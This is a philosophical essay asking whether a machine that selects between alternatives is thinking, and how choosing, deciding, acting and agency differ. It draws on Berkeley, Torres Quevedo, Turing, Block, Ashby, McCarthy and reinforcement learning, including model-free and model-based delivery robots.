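# Whether a machine that chooses is thinking, and whether it moves toward deciding and acting

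## What does it mean to say that a machine chooses, thinks, decides or acts?

In the everyday sense, a machine chooses when it can do more than one thing and something about its situation determines which one it does. Calculators, chess programs and chatbots all choose in this sense, and engineers and philosophers have disagreed for over a century about whether that amounts to thinking. They disagree partly about machines and partly about what the words "choose", "think", "decide" and "act" mean. People usually do these things together, but a machine can do some without the others.

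Edmund Berkeley, an American consultant who had spent ten months of 1945–46 in Howard Aiken's computing laboratory at Harvard, made one of the plainest arguments that a machine that chooses is thinking. His book *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) described the first large automatic calculators for general readers, and its opening chapter discussed whether they think. Because nobody could observe the fine structure of a living brain at work without harming the person, he proposed defining thinking by the behaviour that people call thinking. He gave three examples: adding 12 and 8, choosing a road at a fork, and finding 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo. For each, he described a machine that could do the same. His argument from the fork runs as follows.

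1. Nobody can yet see how a brain thinks, so a definition of thinking has to start from the behaviour that people call thinking.
2. People call it thinking when a walker stops at a fork, reads the signpost and turns left or right.
3. What the walker performs there is an operation of logical choice: she compares her destination with the names on the signpost and takes the road that fits.
4. The relay computer that Bell Laboratories built, by then at work in Aberdeen, Maryland, also performs logical choice. It tests whether a number is bigger than 3, runs one process if it is, and runs another if the number is smaller.
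5. Anything that performs an operation which counts as thinking in a person is itself thinking.
6. Therefore the machine thinks.

Berkeley states every step except step 5, which the argument depends on. He comes closest to defending it when he says that if a dog or a horse could add numbers and tell the answers, we would certainly say that the animal could think. He concludes that a machine can think because it can "calculate, conclude, and choose", so he does not rely on choice alone. He also says that no machine of 1949 could think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all of its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complex situation outside itself, though a fox could do all four. He expected machines to do most of these things in time, and perhaps all.

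### The conditional branch

Programmers call the machine's operation in step 4 a conditional branch, a point in a program where a test settles which instructions run next:

```
read number
if number > 3:
    run process A
else:
    run process B
```

Berkeley mentions numbers bigger and smaller than 3, but not 3 itself. The programmer has to assign 3 to one process or the other, and here it goes to process B.

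A relay contains an electromagnet that pulls on a flap of iron. When there is no current in the coil, a spring holds the flap up, and a separate current flows out through the upper contact. When there is current in the coil, the flap comes down, and the separate current flows out through the lower contact. So if a testing circuit feeds the coil whenever the number exceeds 3, the lower contact can start process A and the upper one process B. A relay cost five to ten dollars and switched in about a hundredth of a second.

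The walker's side of the comparison needs a slightly different program:

```
read destination
for each road at the fork:
    if the sign for that road names destination:
        take that road
```

A machine can also run the walker's program, which supports Berkeley's argument. But the walker's program checks each road against a destination, while the relay computer's program only checks a number against 3 and never examines process A or process B. A programmer had already worked out that A was the right process for large numbers.

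### Torres Quevedo's automata

The idea that machines can choose is older than electronic computing. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, considered conditional branching crucial, according to Randell (1982) in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852–1936) made choosing the main subject of a new science he called automatics.

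His best-known demonstration was a chess-playing machine. According to the Torres Quevedo Museum's *The Chess Player*, the machine, which he built in 1912 and showed in Paris in 1914, played only one ending, with a white king and rook against a human opponent's black king. Electrical contacts sensed the pieces, and a mechanical arm moved the white ones. ChessBase's *Torres y Quevedo's rook endgame automaton* explains that the machine followed a fixed rule that gave checkmate from any starting position, though not always in the fewest moves, because Torres Quevedo had kept the rule simple.

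Torres Quevedo published his theory in January 1914 as "Essays on Automatics". *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2005) reprints long passages from it. He wrote that an automaton needs senses (instruments that respond to the circumstances), limbs (machines that carry out operations) and a supply of energy. Above all it needs discernment, the ability to order the right operation at every moment based on the impressions it is receiving and sometimes on earlier ones. Most people at the time thought that machines could take over manual work but never mental work. He set out to show that an engineer can always, in theory, build an automaton whose every act depends on circumstances, under whatever rules the engineer sets at the start.

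Torres Quevedo's worked example was a machine to calculate a × (y − z)² for one set of values after another, print the results and signal when it had finished. The design included a device for comparing two quantities and, as Randell notes, provision for conditional branching. Torres Quevedo said that the automaton proceeds like an intelligent being that follows certain rules, especially when it has to take one path or another.

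That is very nearly Berkeley's relay computer, about thirty years earlier, but Torres Quevedo did not draw Berkeley's conclusion. A 1915 account of the chess player in *Scientific American*, which Randell quotes, disclaims any suggestion that the machine thinks. Torres Quevedo argued that people should define better where thought is really necessary, because an automaton can do many things that they usually class with thought. When a task that seemed to need thought turns out to need only rules, one can conclude that following the rules is thinking, as Berkeley did, or that the task needed less thought than everyone supposed, and knowing how the relays work doesn't settle which view is right.

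### The terms, in one example

Berkeley's walker "chooses" left or right and "decides" on her route within two sentences, and presumably she then sets off. Software often separates these steps. For example, a small firm might use a program to handle its email. The first version only sorts messages, a later version recommends replies, and the latest sends them. A customer emails to ask if she can move her appointment from Tuesday to Thursday.

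*Selection* is the broadest term and covers any process that produces one of several possible outputs. The program selects when it files the message under "urgent" or "can wait", even if a random number determines which. *Picking* is selection between options when there is no reason to prefer one of them, as when the program has two equally good greetings and uses the first in the list. *Choice* is selection that depends on a comparison of the options. The program chooses when it scores three draft replies for how well each would serve the customer and recommends the one with the highest score. *Deliberation* is working out what the options would lead to before choosing, as when the program finds that agreeing to Thursday would cause a clash with another booking and offering Friday would not. On these definitions, the signpost program chooses. The "bigger than 3" test selects, but whether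 it chooses is less clear, because it compares a number with a threshold and doesn't compare the options.

So far, someone at the firm reads the recommendation and may ignore it. A *decision* is a choice that the system will carry out unless something intervenes. If the program queues the Friday reply to go out at five o'clock unless somebody cancels it, the program has decided. (The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used the words the other way round, with "decide" for what computers do and "choose" for what people do.) An *action* is a change that a system makes in its surroundings because of what it selected. Sending the reply is an action. Moving a message into a folder is also an action, though a small one that anyone can undo, so even the version that only sorts messages acts a little.

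*Autonomy* is how far a system decides and acts without human approval. One firm might approve every reply its program writes, another only those that promise a refund, and a third none. Whether the system sets its own goals is a separate matter. A program that answers two hundred customers a day with nobody checking has considerable autonomy, even though the firm's owner gave it the goal. In Berkeley's list of abilities, mechanical brains could likewise "work unattended" but could not determine all their own instructions.

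The following terms come from newer systems, though some also fit old machines. A *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, that determines a system's output from its situation; Torres Quevedo built his chess player's policy into its mechanism. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. In the email program, it would draft the replies. Its *chain of thought* is the text in which it reasons before it answers, such as a few lines about the clash on Thursday. It can send a message only through a *tool call*, which is output that the surrounding software executes as an operation.

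An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. The email program becomes an agent if it waits for the customer's answer and keeps writing until she has an appointment. Torres Quevedo's chess machine of 1912 also met this definition, since it moved, registered the opponent's reply and moved again until it gave checkmate. He wrote of automata that carry out a series of acts towards a definite end. A system can therefore be an agent without anyone having shown that it thinks.

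### Three readings of "thinking"

"Thinking" resists a single definition of this kind, because the parties to the dispute mean different things by it.

Some people who say that a machine thinks mean that it behaves in ways that would require thought in a person. Berkeley's first chapter and Alan Turing's 1950 essay both rely on this meaning. *Puede pensar una maquina* (2024), the Spanish edition of Turing's essay, replaces the question of whether machines can think with questions about a game in which an interrogator tries to tell from the answers whether a person or a machine is replying. Turing thought it an advantage that the game sharply separates a person's physical abilities from their intellectual ones, since convincing skin would hardly help a thinking machine. He also predicted, in a passage quoted in Garrido's *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo* (2003), that in about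 fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the other party correctly after five minutes of conversation.

Others mean a certain kind of inner process. On this reading, two machines can behave alike although only one of them thinks. Torres Quevedo described a good test case while arguing against Descartes, who had granted that an automaton might talk but not that it might talk sensibly. His imagined machine has a large bank of switches, each with one position for every letter, digit and punctuation mark. Someone spells out a question on the switches, and each complete setting triggers its own electromagnet, which starts a phonograph recording of the answer the builder prepared for that question. The machine could discuss anything, but Torres Quevedo said it would do no reasoning of its own, because its builder would have thought for it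 in advance.

He conceded that the machine would not be easy to build. In fact, nobody will ever build it, because with 30 signs, even questions of just 100 characters would require a number of settings that is 148 digits long. So when a machine of practical size converses well on any subject, that is at least some evidence that it does more than look up prepared answers.

The process reading still leaves open which processes count as thinking. Berkeley defines thinking broadly in his second chapter, as "computing, reasoning, and other handling of information", and in his first he calls storing information and then referring to it the basic operation of all thinking. The bank of switches does only that, so it thinks by Berkeley's standard but not by Torres Quevedo's.

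The remaining reading requires the machine to understand what its symbols mean or to have subjective experience. Correct answers do not prove either. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this with a man in a closed booth who matches Chinese questions to stored Chinese answers but knows no Chinese, and Garrido regards the bank of switches as an early version of that booth. Berkeley says little about this. He writes that handling information means changing marks into other marks "in ways that have meaning", but he does not address whether the marks need to mean anything to the machine.

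Whether his conclusion about the relay computer follows therefore depends on the reading of "thinking". A person who sorts numbers into those above 3 and those below has to think a little, so if thinking is behaviour, the conclusion follows. If thinking is a process, the conclusion follows only if one comparison with a fixed number is enough of a process to count. If thinking requires understanding or experience, the argument supports neither answer, since none of its steps involves them. The answers for planning programs and language models also depend on the reading. Evidence that such a system works out consequences before it chooses is directly relevant to whether it thinks in the process sense, but much less relevant to whether it understands or feels anything.

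## Is every selection between alternatives a thought?

Berkeley's argument depends on the unstated assumption that anything performing an operation that counts as thinking in a person is itself thinking. Some very simple devices select between alternatives, but few people would say they think. If one of these devices does what the walker does at the fork, then either it thinks or the assumption is false. Finding out where the choosing happens in each case also helps, because a person has often done it beforehand.

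### A coin, a thermostat and a branch

If the walker tosses a coin at the fork, the coin selects a road, but nothing about either road affects which one. She was thinking when she decided to use a coin, but the toss itself involved no thought or comparison, so selecting isn't always thinking. This doesn't contradict Berkeley, who wrote of "logical choice" and whose walker compares her destination with a signpost.

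A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set temperature, but it doesn't compare heating the room with not heating it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a simple thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. The householder chose the set temperature, and an engineer had already worked out that a cold room needs heat.

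The relay computer's "bigger than 3" test is even simpler than the thermostat's, since it has one threshold and the thermostat has two. Berkeley lists "Look at a result, and make a choice" among the kinds of thinking that mechanical brains can do. A thermostat does this with a temperature, so anyone who counts the relay computer's test as a thought should count the thermostat's switching as one too.

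Berkeley's first chapter also describes a harder case, the nerve cell, which has an all-or-none response and fires only when a stimulus reaches a certain strength. By his estimate, the brain has about 10 billion cells that perform this threshold test. If performing the test is enough for thinking, then every one of those cells thinks, which hardly anyone believes. Relays don't differ from nerve cells by responding to numbers, because a relay responds only to a current, which stands for a number because engineers arranged the circuit that way.

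If billions of nerve cells that don't think can make up a brain that does, the same might be true of relays, so the nerve cell doesn't rule out thinking machines. But it does suggest that a single test isn't enough for thinking, and that thinking depends on how many such tests there are and how they fit together.

### A table of every reply

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that performs far better than a thermostat but, in his view, still isn't intelligent. It resembles Torres Quevedo's bank of switches, but it can hold a conversation. Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* notes that only a finite number of different grammatical sentences could occur in a conversation of any fixed length. In principle, then, programmers could write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store the complete list in the machine.

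1. The person types a remark.
2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints its second line.
3. The person types another remark.
4. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far, prints its fourth line, and continues in this way until the hour is over.

Because each search covers everything either side has typed, the machine can return to an earlier joke or correct itself, which the bank of switches could not. According to the lecture outline *The Mind as Computer 1*, Block was testing a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. His machine has that capacity, but he argued that it still has no intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces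 it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, and one could still lack intelligence.

The machine's search has the same form as the program for the walker at the fork:

```
read the conversation so far
for each stored conversation:
    if it begins with the conversation so far:
        print its next line and stop
```

The table checks stored conversations the way the walker's program checks roads, so it makes a choice in whatever sense that program does. By Berkeley's standard, the table also thinks, as does the bank of switches.

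It is more natural to say, as Torres Quevedo did of his switches, that the thinking happened earlier. Whoever wrote a good reply to an odd remark had to understand the remark, while the machine only has to find the reply. Some people accept that the table lacks intelligence but say the fault lies in its conversation, not its processing, because it only repeats what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor reciting lines that a friend whispers to him. But a listener can't tell a recited line from an original one from the words alone. Telling them apart requires looking at where the words came from, which is most of what Block wanted to establish.

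### Machines that wait for a choice

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, used the word "choice" for something that an outside operator does, not the machine. Each machine in his paper has a finite number of internal conditions and scans one square of a paper tape at a time. He called the current condition and the scanned symbol together the configuration. The configuration completely determines the next move of an *automatic machine*, but only partially determines that of a *choice machine*, which can't continue from an ambiguous configuration until the operator has made "some arbitrary choice".

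Turing's first example of an automatic machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. In its starting condition it prints a 0. If someone adds a second rule for that condition, under which it prints a 1, the machine stops whenever it returns to that condition and the operator has to tell it which rule to apply. Turing had mathematical proofs in mind, where several rules may apply at the same point. He calls the operator's choice "arbitrary" only in the sense that the machine's rules don't favour either move. The operator may have a good reason for her choice, such as a theorem she is trying to reach.

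The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* mentions that an external device could take the operator's place. The two machines together would then need no one outside them. So whether a machine makes its own choices depends partly on which components we count as part of it.

Turing went on to discuss only automatic machines, but computer scientists later defined two other kinds that can have more than one possible move. A *nondeterministic* machine accepts an input if at least one possible sequence of moves leads to acceptance. It has no operator and, despite its name, does nothing at random. The definition requires only that such a sequence exists, although people sometimes describe the machine as guessing the right move every time. An ordinary computer can get the same result by trying all the sequences, but this soon becomes slow because two possible moves at every step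 give 1,048,576 sequences of 20 steps. A *probabilistic* machine selects its moves at random, as if by tossing a coin. It is equivalent to an automatic machine that reads random digits from a second tape and branches on them in the usual way.

| Machine | What happens when two moves are possible | Where the selection happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | This never occurs | In the rules, which someone wrote in advance |
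| Choice | The machine waits | In the operator |
| Nondeterministic | Both moves count as possible | Nowhere |
| Probabilistic | A random digit settles the move | In the source of random digits |

None of the four has to compare its possible moves, although a programmer could give an automatic machine rules for doing so. Adding randomness doesn't make any of them compare moves, whether or not it contributes to free will.

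### Picking and choosing

Shoppers often have to take one of several options without any reason to prefer it. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish this from choosing, in which taking one alternative is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. When people have no such preference, they pick. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper who takes one can from a supermarket row of identical Campbell's soups. She argues that people pick all the time, and that life in a commercial society would be much harder if they tried to choose instead.

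Picking needn't be random. People tend to take an item from the middle of a row of identical goods. This habit helps explain why a shopper took a particular can, but it isn't her reason for taking it. Picking can also make sense when the options differ, if finding out how they differ would take too much time, as with two hotels that both look satisfactory.

Programs need a way to pick as well, or they would get stuck like a choice machine without an operator. The email program from the previous section might do it like this:

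```
score every draft reply
keep the drafts that share the highest score
if only one is left:
    recommend it
else:
    recommend one of them at random
```

Suppose there are eight drafts, the third and fifth share the highest score, and the program recommends the third. The firm's owner can see from the scores why it did not recommend the first, but the only explanation for why it did not recommend the fifth is a random number. The program chose the third draft over the first and picked it over the fifth, so one output can be both a choice and a pick, depending on the alternative it is compared with.

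The program's scores at least function like preferences, even though the firm decided what earns a high score. A strict reader of Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser might still object that a program has no preferences. The relay computer that tests for numbers bigger than 3 doesn't even rank process A above, below or equal to process B, so by their definition it neither chooses nor picks.

### Intelligence as selection

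The cases so far suggest that selecting is too simple to amount to thinking, but the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that intelligence consisted of the ability to select well. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he began by arguing that correct answers are easy to produce. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, whose 13 symbols can be encoded in 73 binary digits if each is drawn from a set of 50. Air molecules turn left or right as they collide. If we read each turn as a binary digit, Ashby calculated, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

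A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as happily write that the sum is 2. After some mathematical experience the child stops writing the false versions, and so becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby took the same view of genius. He thought that new ideas are easy to generate, and that a genius is remarkable for sorting them with such discrimination. He declined to discuss what intelligence "really" is, because people have problems and want answers, and getting an answer always means selecting it from the other possibilities.

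On this view, one can measure selection by counting yes-or-no answers. The most efficient method halves the remaining options with each answer. One million options become 500,000 after one answer, 250,000 after two, about 1,000 after ten and one after twenty. It takes twenty because nineteen answers can distinguish only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 options, while twenty can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. In general, singling out one option in N takes about log₂ N answers. Inspecting the million options one by one would take about half a million answers on average, nearly all of them "reject".

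The twenty answers are a minimum, and the figure doesn't show how hard they are to obtain. Ashby pointed out that the difficulty depends greatly on whether a problem can be solved in parts. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But if each component can be settled separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one test a second they take little more than a day.

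The idea that intelligence is selection is the best support available for Berkeley's unstated step. The relay computer's test gives one yes-or-no answer, while a brilliant solution to a hard problem might require hundreds. If the idea is right, the two differ in degree, and even the relay computer has a little intelligence.

Some devices that can select from a great many alternatives, however, seem no more thoughtful than the relay computer. Berkeley mentions that a dial telephone system can select one of 7 million telephones. This selection requires about 23 yes-or-no answers, and the caller supplies all of them by dialling the number. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby says that people and machines can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The telephone system receives all the information it needs and has very little processing to do.

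Ashby knew that a machine's designer might seem to deserve all the credit for its selections, but he replied that selection can be amplified. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is one yes-or-no selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is equivalent to 15.6 yes-or-no selections. A small selection has brought about a large one, just as a gardener who selects a sieve leaves it to select the stones. But the secretary is using a lookup table, and whoever compiled the directory had already matched the names with the numbers. Ashby's measure doesn't distinguish between finding a stored answer and working one out.

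Ashby's Homeostat illustrates his point better. It had four boxes of components that acted on each other, and four needles that were supposed to stay in the centre. Whenever the needles strayed, the machine switched its internal settings to another of about 300,000 random combinations, and it kept doing this until the needles were stable. The designer had not worked out which combinations would succeed, so the machine selected something that nobody had selected for it. In effect, it combined a coin toss with a thermostat, picking settings at random and rejecting those that didn't keep the needles stable. But it could not predict what a setting would do before trying it.

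The designer also provided the list of combinations. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* treats selection as only half of intelligence. The other half is drawing the distinctions that create the options, and Ashby focused mostly on selection.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed three beliefs to his thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

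McCarthy held that the beliefs ascribed to a machine should be reasonably consistent and change in sensible ways, such as through observation, and that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. He also thought we should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to explain the behaviour, which means none for a stone. Complexity isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to find beliefs for it. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy.

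Describing his own heating system in terms of beliefs and attempts let him list a few possible faults without tracing the wiring. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Instead, he found that a controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

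The philosopher John Searle found all this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim for the computer, and recalls that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy named the same three. In a draft where he writes of "thoughts" as well as beliefs, McCarthy (1983) argued that leaving out such trivial cases would be like starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing. Mathematicians have found that the system works best with zero and one included.

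McCarthy's standard of legitimacy has a difficulty. Saying that a woman believes the room is too cold suggests that she might fetch a jumper, complain, or doubt the thermometer. Saying it of a thermostat gives much less information, suggesting only that it will turn on the heating. McCarthy could reply that he was ascribing one quality at a time. In another 1983 draft, he rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has a mind and treated mental qualities piecemeal instead.

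That reply defends the claim that the thermostat has beliefs, but it does little to support Berkeley. McCarthy said that the thermostat does no reasoning and that there is no need to say it understands the concept "too cold". The structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is in our language, not in the thermostat. So even if the thermostat has beliefs, it does none of the things that make people want to call the walker's choice thinking.

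### Which premise fails

The relay computer doesn't compare its two processes, which weakens Berkeley's argument, but this is easy to repair because a computer can run the signpost program instead. The argument still fails at its unstated step, at least if thinking is a certain kind of inner process.

When people say that the walker is thinking, they mean more than that she matched two names. She recognised that the road divided, understood that the words on the board named places, and remembered where she wanted to go. If the sign had pointed back the way she came, she might have suspected that someone had turned it round. Berkeley treats the comparison alone as thinking, and Block's table performs the same comparison without any of these other abilities.

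Berkeley's remark about animals that add makes the step seem stronger than it is. A dog that could add would astonish people, and they would take its adding as a sign of thinking because they would assume it could do many other clever things. An animal's abilities usually come together, but an adding machine can only add, so its adding is much weaker evidence of thinking. A more defensible version of the step would require a machine to have enough of the walker's operations, working together in something like the way they do in her. The Bell Laboratories relay computer doesn't meet that requirement, though later machines might.

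The argument does hold if thinking is behaviour, because the unstated step is then true almost by definition. But a person would also have to think a little to watch a thermometer and turn the heating on and off, or to connect telephone calls by hand. On this reading, thermostats and telephone exchanges think too, so Berkeley's conclusion is true but much less remarkable than the title of his book suggests.

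## Does choosing by planning count as thinking where choosing by habit does not?

Someone who walks the same way to work every day turns left at the fork "without thinking". One morning she learns that the left road is flooded. She works out where the right road comes out and how late she will be, and turns right. She chooses in both cases, but most people would call only the second choice thinking. If deliberation makes the difference, it may also be what the thermostat and Block's table of conversations lack.

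Programs can choose by habit or by planning. A *model-free* system chooses using stored values of past actions, and a *model-based* system chooses by predicting what each action would lead to. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy for choosing actions so that later ones earn more.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

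Suppose a delivery robot can leave its depot by a left or a right route, and each trip earns a reward for the parcels it delivers. The model-free version of the robot stores one number, Q, for each route. It takes the route with the higher Q and then updates that number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The reward from the trip is r, and α is the learning rate, a fraction that controls how far one trip moves the stored value Q. The difference r − Q is the *prediction error*. If r equals Q, Q does not change.

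The robot starts with a value of 10 for left and 6 for right, and its learning rate is 0.1. Then a door on the left route closes, and every trip that way earns 0. The first failure changes the left value to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. Each further failure removes a tenth of the remaining value, so after n failures it is 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Failed trips | Value of left | Value of right | Next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
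| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | Left |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | Left |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.0 | Left |
| 3 | 7.3 | 6.0 | Left |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Left |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Right |

The robot drives to the closed door five times before it switches. With a learning rate of 0.5 it would switch after one failure, because the left value would drop to 5, but it would also abandon a good route after one unlucky trip. It might then never go back, since the formula only updates the route that the robot takes. Engineers usually deal with this by making such systems occasionally act at random.

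The model-based version has a map. For each route it lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

When the door is certain to be open, going left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. If somebody marks the door as closed on the map, going left is worth 0, and the robot goes right on its next trip without having failed once. The robot can also plan when it is uncertain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the door is closed, going left is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is still more than the 6 for going right. Above 40 per cent, going right is better. If nobody marks the map, the planner has to drive to the closed door too, but one trip is enough to correct the map.

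An action often leads only to more choices. The planner then repeats the calculation for those choices, and for the ones after them, and works backwards to the best first step. In a game such as chess, it assumes the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the planner, a procedure called minimax.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik similarly wrote that an organism with a "small scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* traces the earliest work on reinforcement learning to this idea and says that methods without a model followed in the late 1980s. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* quotes a shorter description of planning, "trying things in your head", which is close to an everyday definition of thinking a choice through.

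### Testing for a habit

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour in much the same way. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook on the distinction. In their account, a stimulus triggers a habit, which then runs more or less automatically, while goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing what a goal is worth and how actions lead to it.

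The outcome-devaluation test can distinguish planning from habit in animals. A researcher trains a rat to press a lever for food, then, away from the lever, makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. When the rat returns to the lever, it will press less if its pressing is goal-directed, because it no longer wants the food. If its pressing is a habit, it will carry on. The lever delivers no food during the test, because even a habit would weaken as the rat learned from each press that the food was no longer good.

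Devaluation changes what an action's result is worth, whereas the robot's closed door changes where the action leads. The firm could devalue the robot's outcome by deciding it no longer needs the parcels on the left route delivered. The planner stores the parcels' value separately from the route to them, so somebody can set the value to 0 and the robot will go right. The model-free robot stores only the number 10, with no record of what it was for, so it will keep going left until enough worthless trips have lowered the number.

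### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that this difference matters for what kind of agent a machine can be. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that agency comes in a range of forms. He argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those which search ahead with a model are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". (In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he had argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which copy correct answers, are not.)

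The two robots suggest one way to defend the claim about reasons.

1. A reason for an action is a fact that counts in favour of it. The closed door on the left is a reason to go right.
2. To act for that reason, a system has to go right because of the fact, and because of the way the fact bears on its goal.
3. The planner's map has an entry for the door and another for the value of the parcels, and its search combines the two.
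4. If either entry changes, the planner's ranking of the routes changes to suit, without any new training.
5. So the planner goes right because the left door is closed and the parcels there are out of reach, which is how people explain an action done for a reason.

The model-free robot also ends up going right, partly because the door is closed. But it would have done exactly the same if thieves had emptied the left-hand depot or a fault had set its rewards to 0, because its stored value falls to 5.9 in every case.

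Step 3 is the most open to doubt. It treats an entry on a map as if the robot had considered a fact, and someone who thinks that reasons require understanding will reject that. Another difficulty is that the planner can be very simple:

```
for each route:
    for each place it may lead to:
        multiply the value of the place by its probability
    add up the results
take the route with the highest total
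```

This program is barely longer than the signpost program. If running it is thinking, then thinking requires nearly as little as Berkeley believed. The natural reply is that planning comes in degrees. This robot can respond to a closed door and a change in the value of parcels, while the woman on her way to work can respond to floods, roadworks or a friend's invitation. Unlike the thermostat, the small planner can compare actions by their consequences, but only to a very limited degree.

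Some philosophers hold that all agency requires prediction. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines the essential property of agency as the ability to model what one's actions would lead to. By that standard, neither the model-free robot nor Torres Quevedo's chess machine is an agent, although both pursue a goal. Butlin's range of forms seems more useful here because it lets us call the model-free robot a simple kind of agent and still say that planning adds something.

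### Intentions without a model

Others think planning matters less than this suggests. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free system can have intentions. Their interest is partly legal. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, so a court that could never find intentions in an algorithm could not apply fraud law to it.

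They start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not include planning. A reinforcement learning system has a reward function, so it arguably wants the results that earn it reward. During training, actions that brought about such a result became more likely. In use, the system follows a policy formed by that experience, which might count as acting on a belief.

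Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching "belief" too far, because a model-free system can't predict what its action will lead to. They offer another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. For systems that store expected rewards, they suggest looking for something like disappointment. The delivery robot has a simple version of this when it first reaches the closed door and its prediction error is 0 − 10 = −10.

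Ashton and Franklin also point out that people act intentionally out of habit. A driver who brakes at a red light means to stop, even though she doesn't deliberate. In Daniel Kahneman's popular theory, such responses belong to the fast, effortless System 1, and careful reasoning belongs to the slow System 2. Ashton and Franklin compare model-free systems to System 1 and model-based systems to System 2, but warn that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems.

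The braking example is persuasive about intentions but doesn't help much with thinking. The driver intended to stop without working anything out, so an action can be intentional without resulting from thought at the time. She could also explain afterwards that she braked because the light was red and other cars might have been crossing. Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free system can't give such explanations, and that we may be able to call it intentional only if we consider it together with the environment in which it trained. That makes the intention partly a fact about the robot's history, whereas the planner's reason is on its map when it chooses.

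### Why behaviour may not settle it

If the process matters, we need to know which process a machine uses, and watching it may not be enough to tell. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs make exactly the same moves at noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, working out the consequences of every move. The other looks up each position in a large table and plays the move it finds there. Unlike Block's table of conversations, this table is easy to build, because only a few thousand positions can arise.

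The robots looked different only because something changed, but even a sudden change of behaviour can mislead an observer. Suppose that a light at the depot comes on whenever the left door is closed, and that the model-free robot has trained through many closures. It now stores separate values for each route with the light on and off, and the value of left with the light on is close to 0. The next time the light comes on, the robot turns right immediately. It has only compared two stored numbers, though an observer might think it had reasoned about the door. An observer can also mistake a planner for a robot acting by habit, since a planner with an out-of-date map will keep driving to a closed door.

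A better test makes a change that the system could not have met in training. This is feasible with a rat because the researcher can control most of its experience with the lever. It is much harder with a system trained on billions of examples, since nobody can easily say what it has never met. Some simple rules also work well in new places. A commenter on the post gave the example of a program that always follows the right-hand wall, which will get it out of any maze without free-standing walls. The program has no map, but from outside it looks as if it is trying to reach the exit.

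The same reader thought that habit and goal-directed thought lie on a spectrum. If so, the useful question is how much a system predicts and how far its predictions affect what it does. Researchers have recently been able to study this by looking inside neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called parameters.

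### Chess without search

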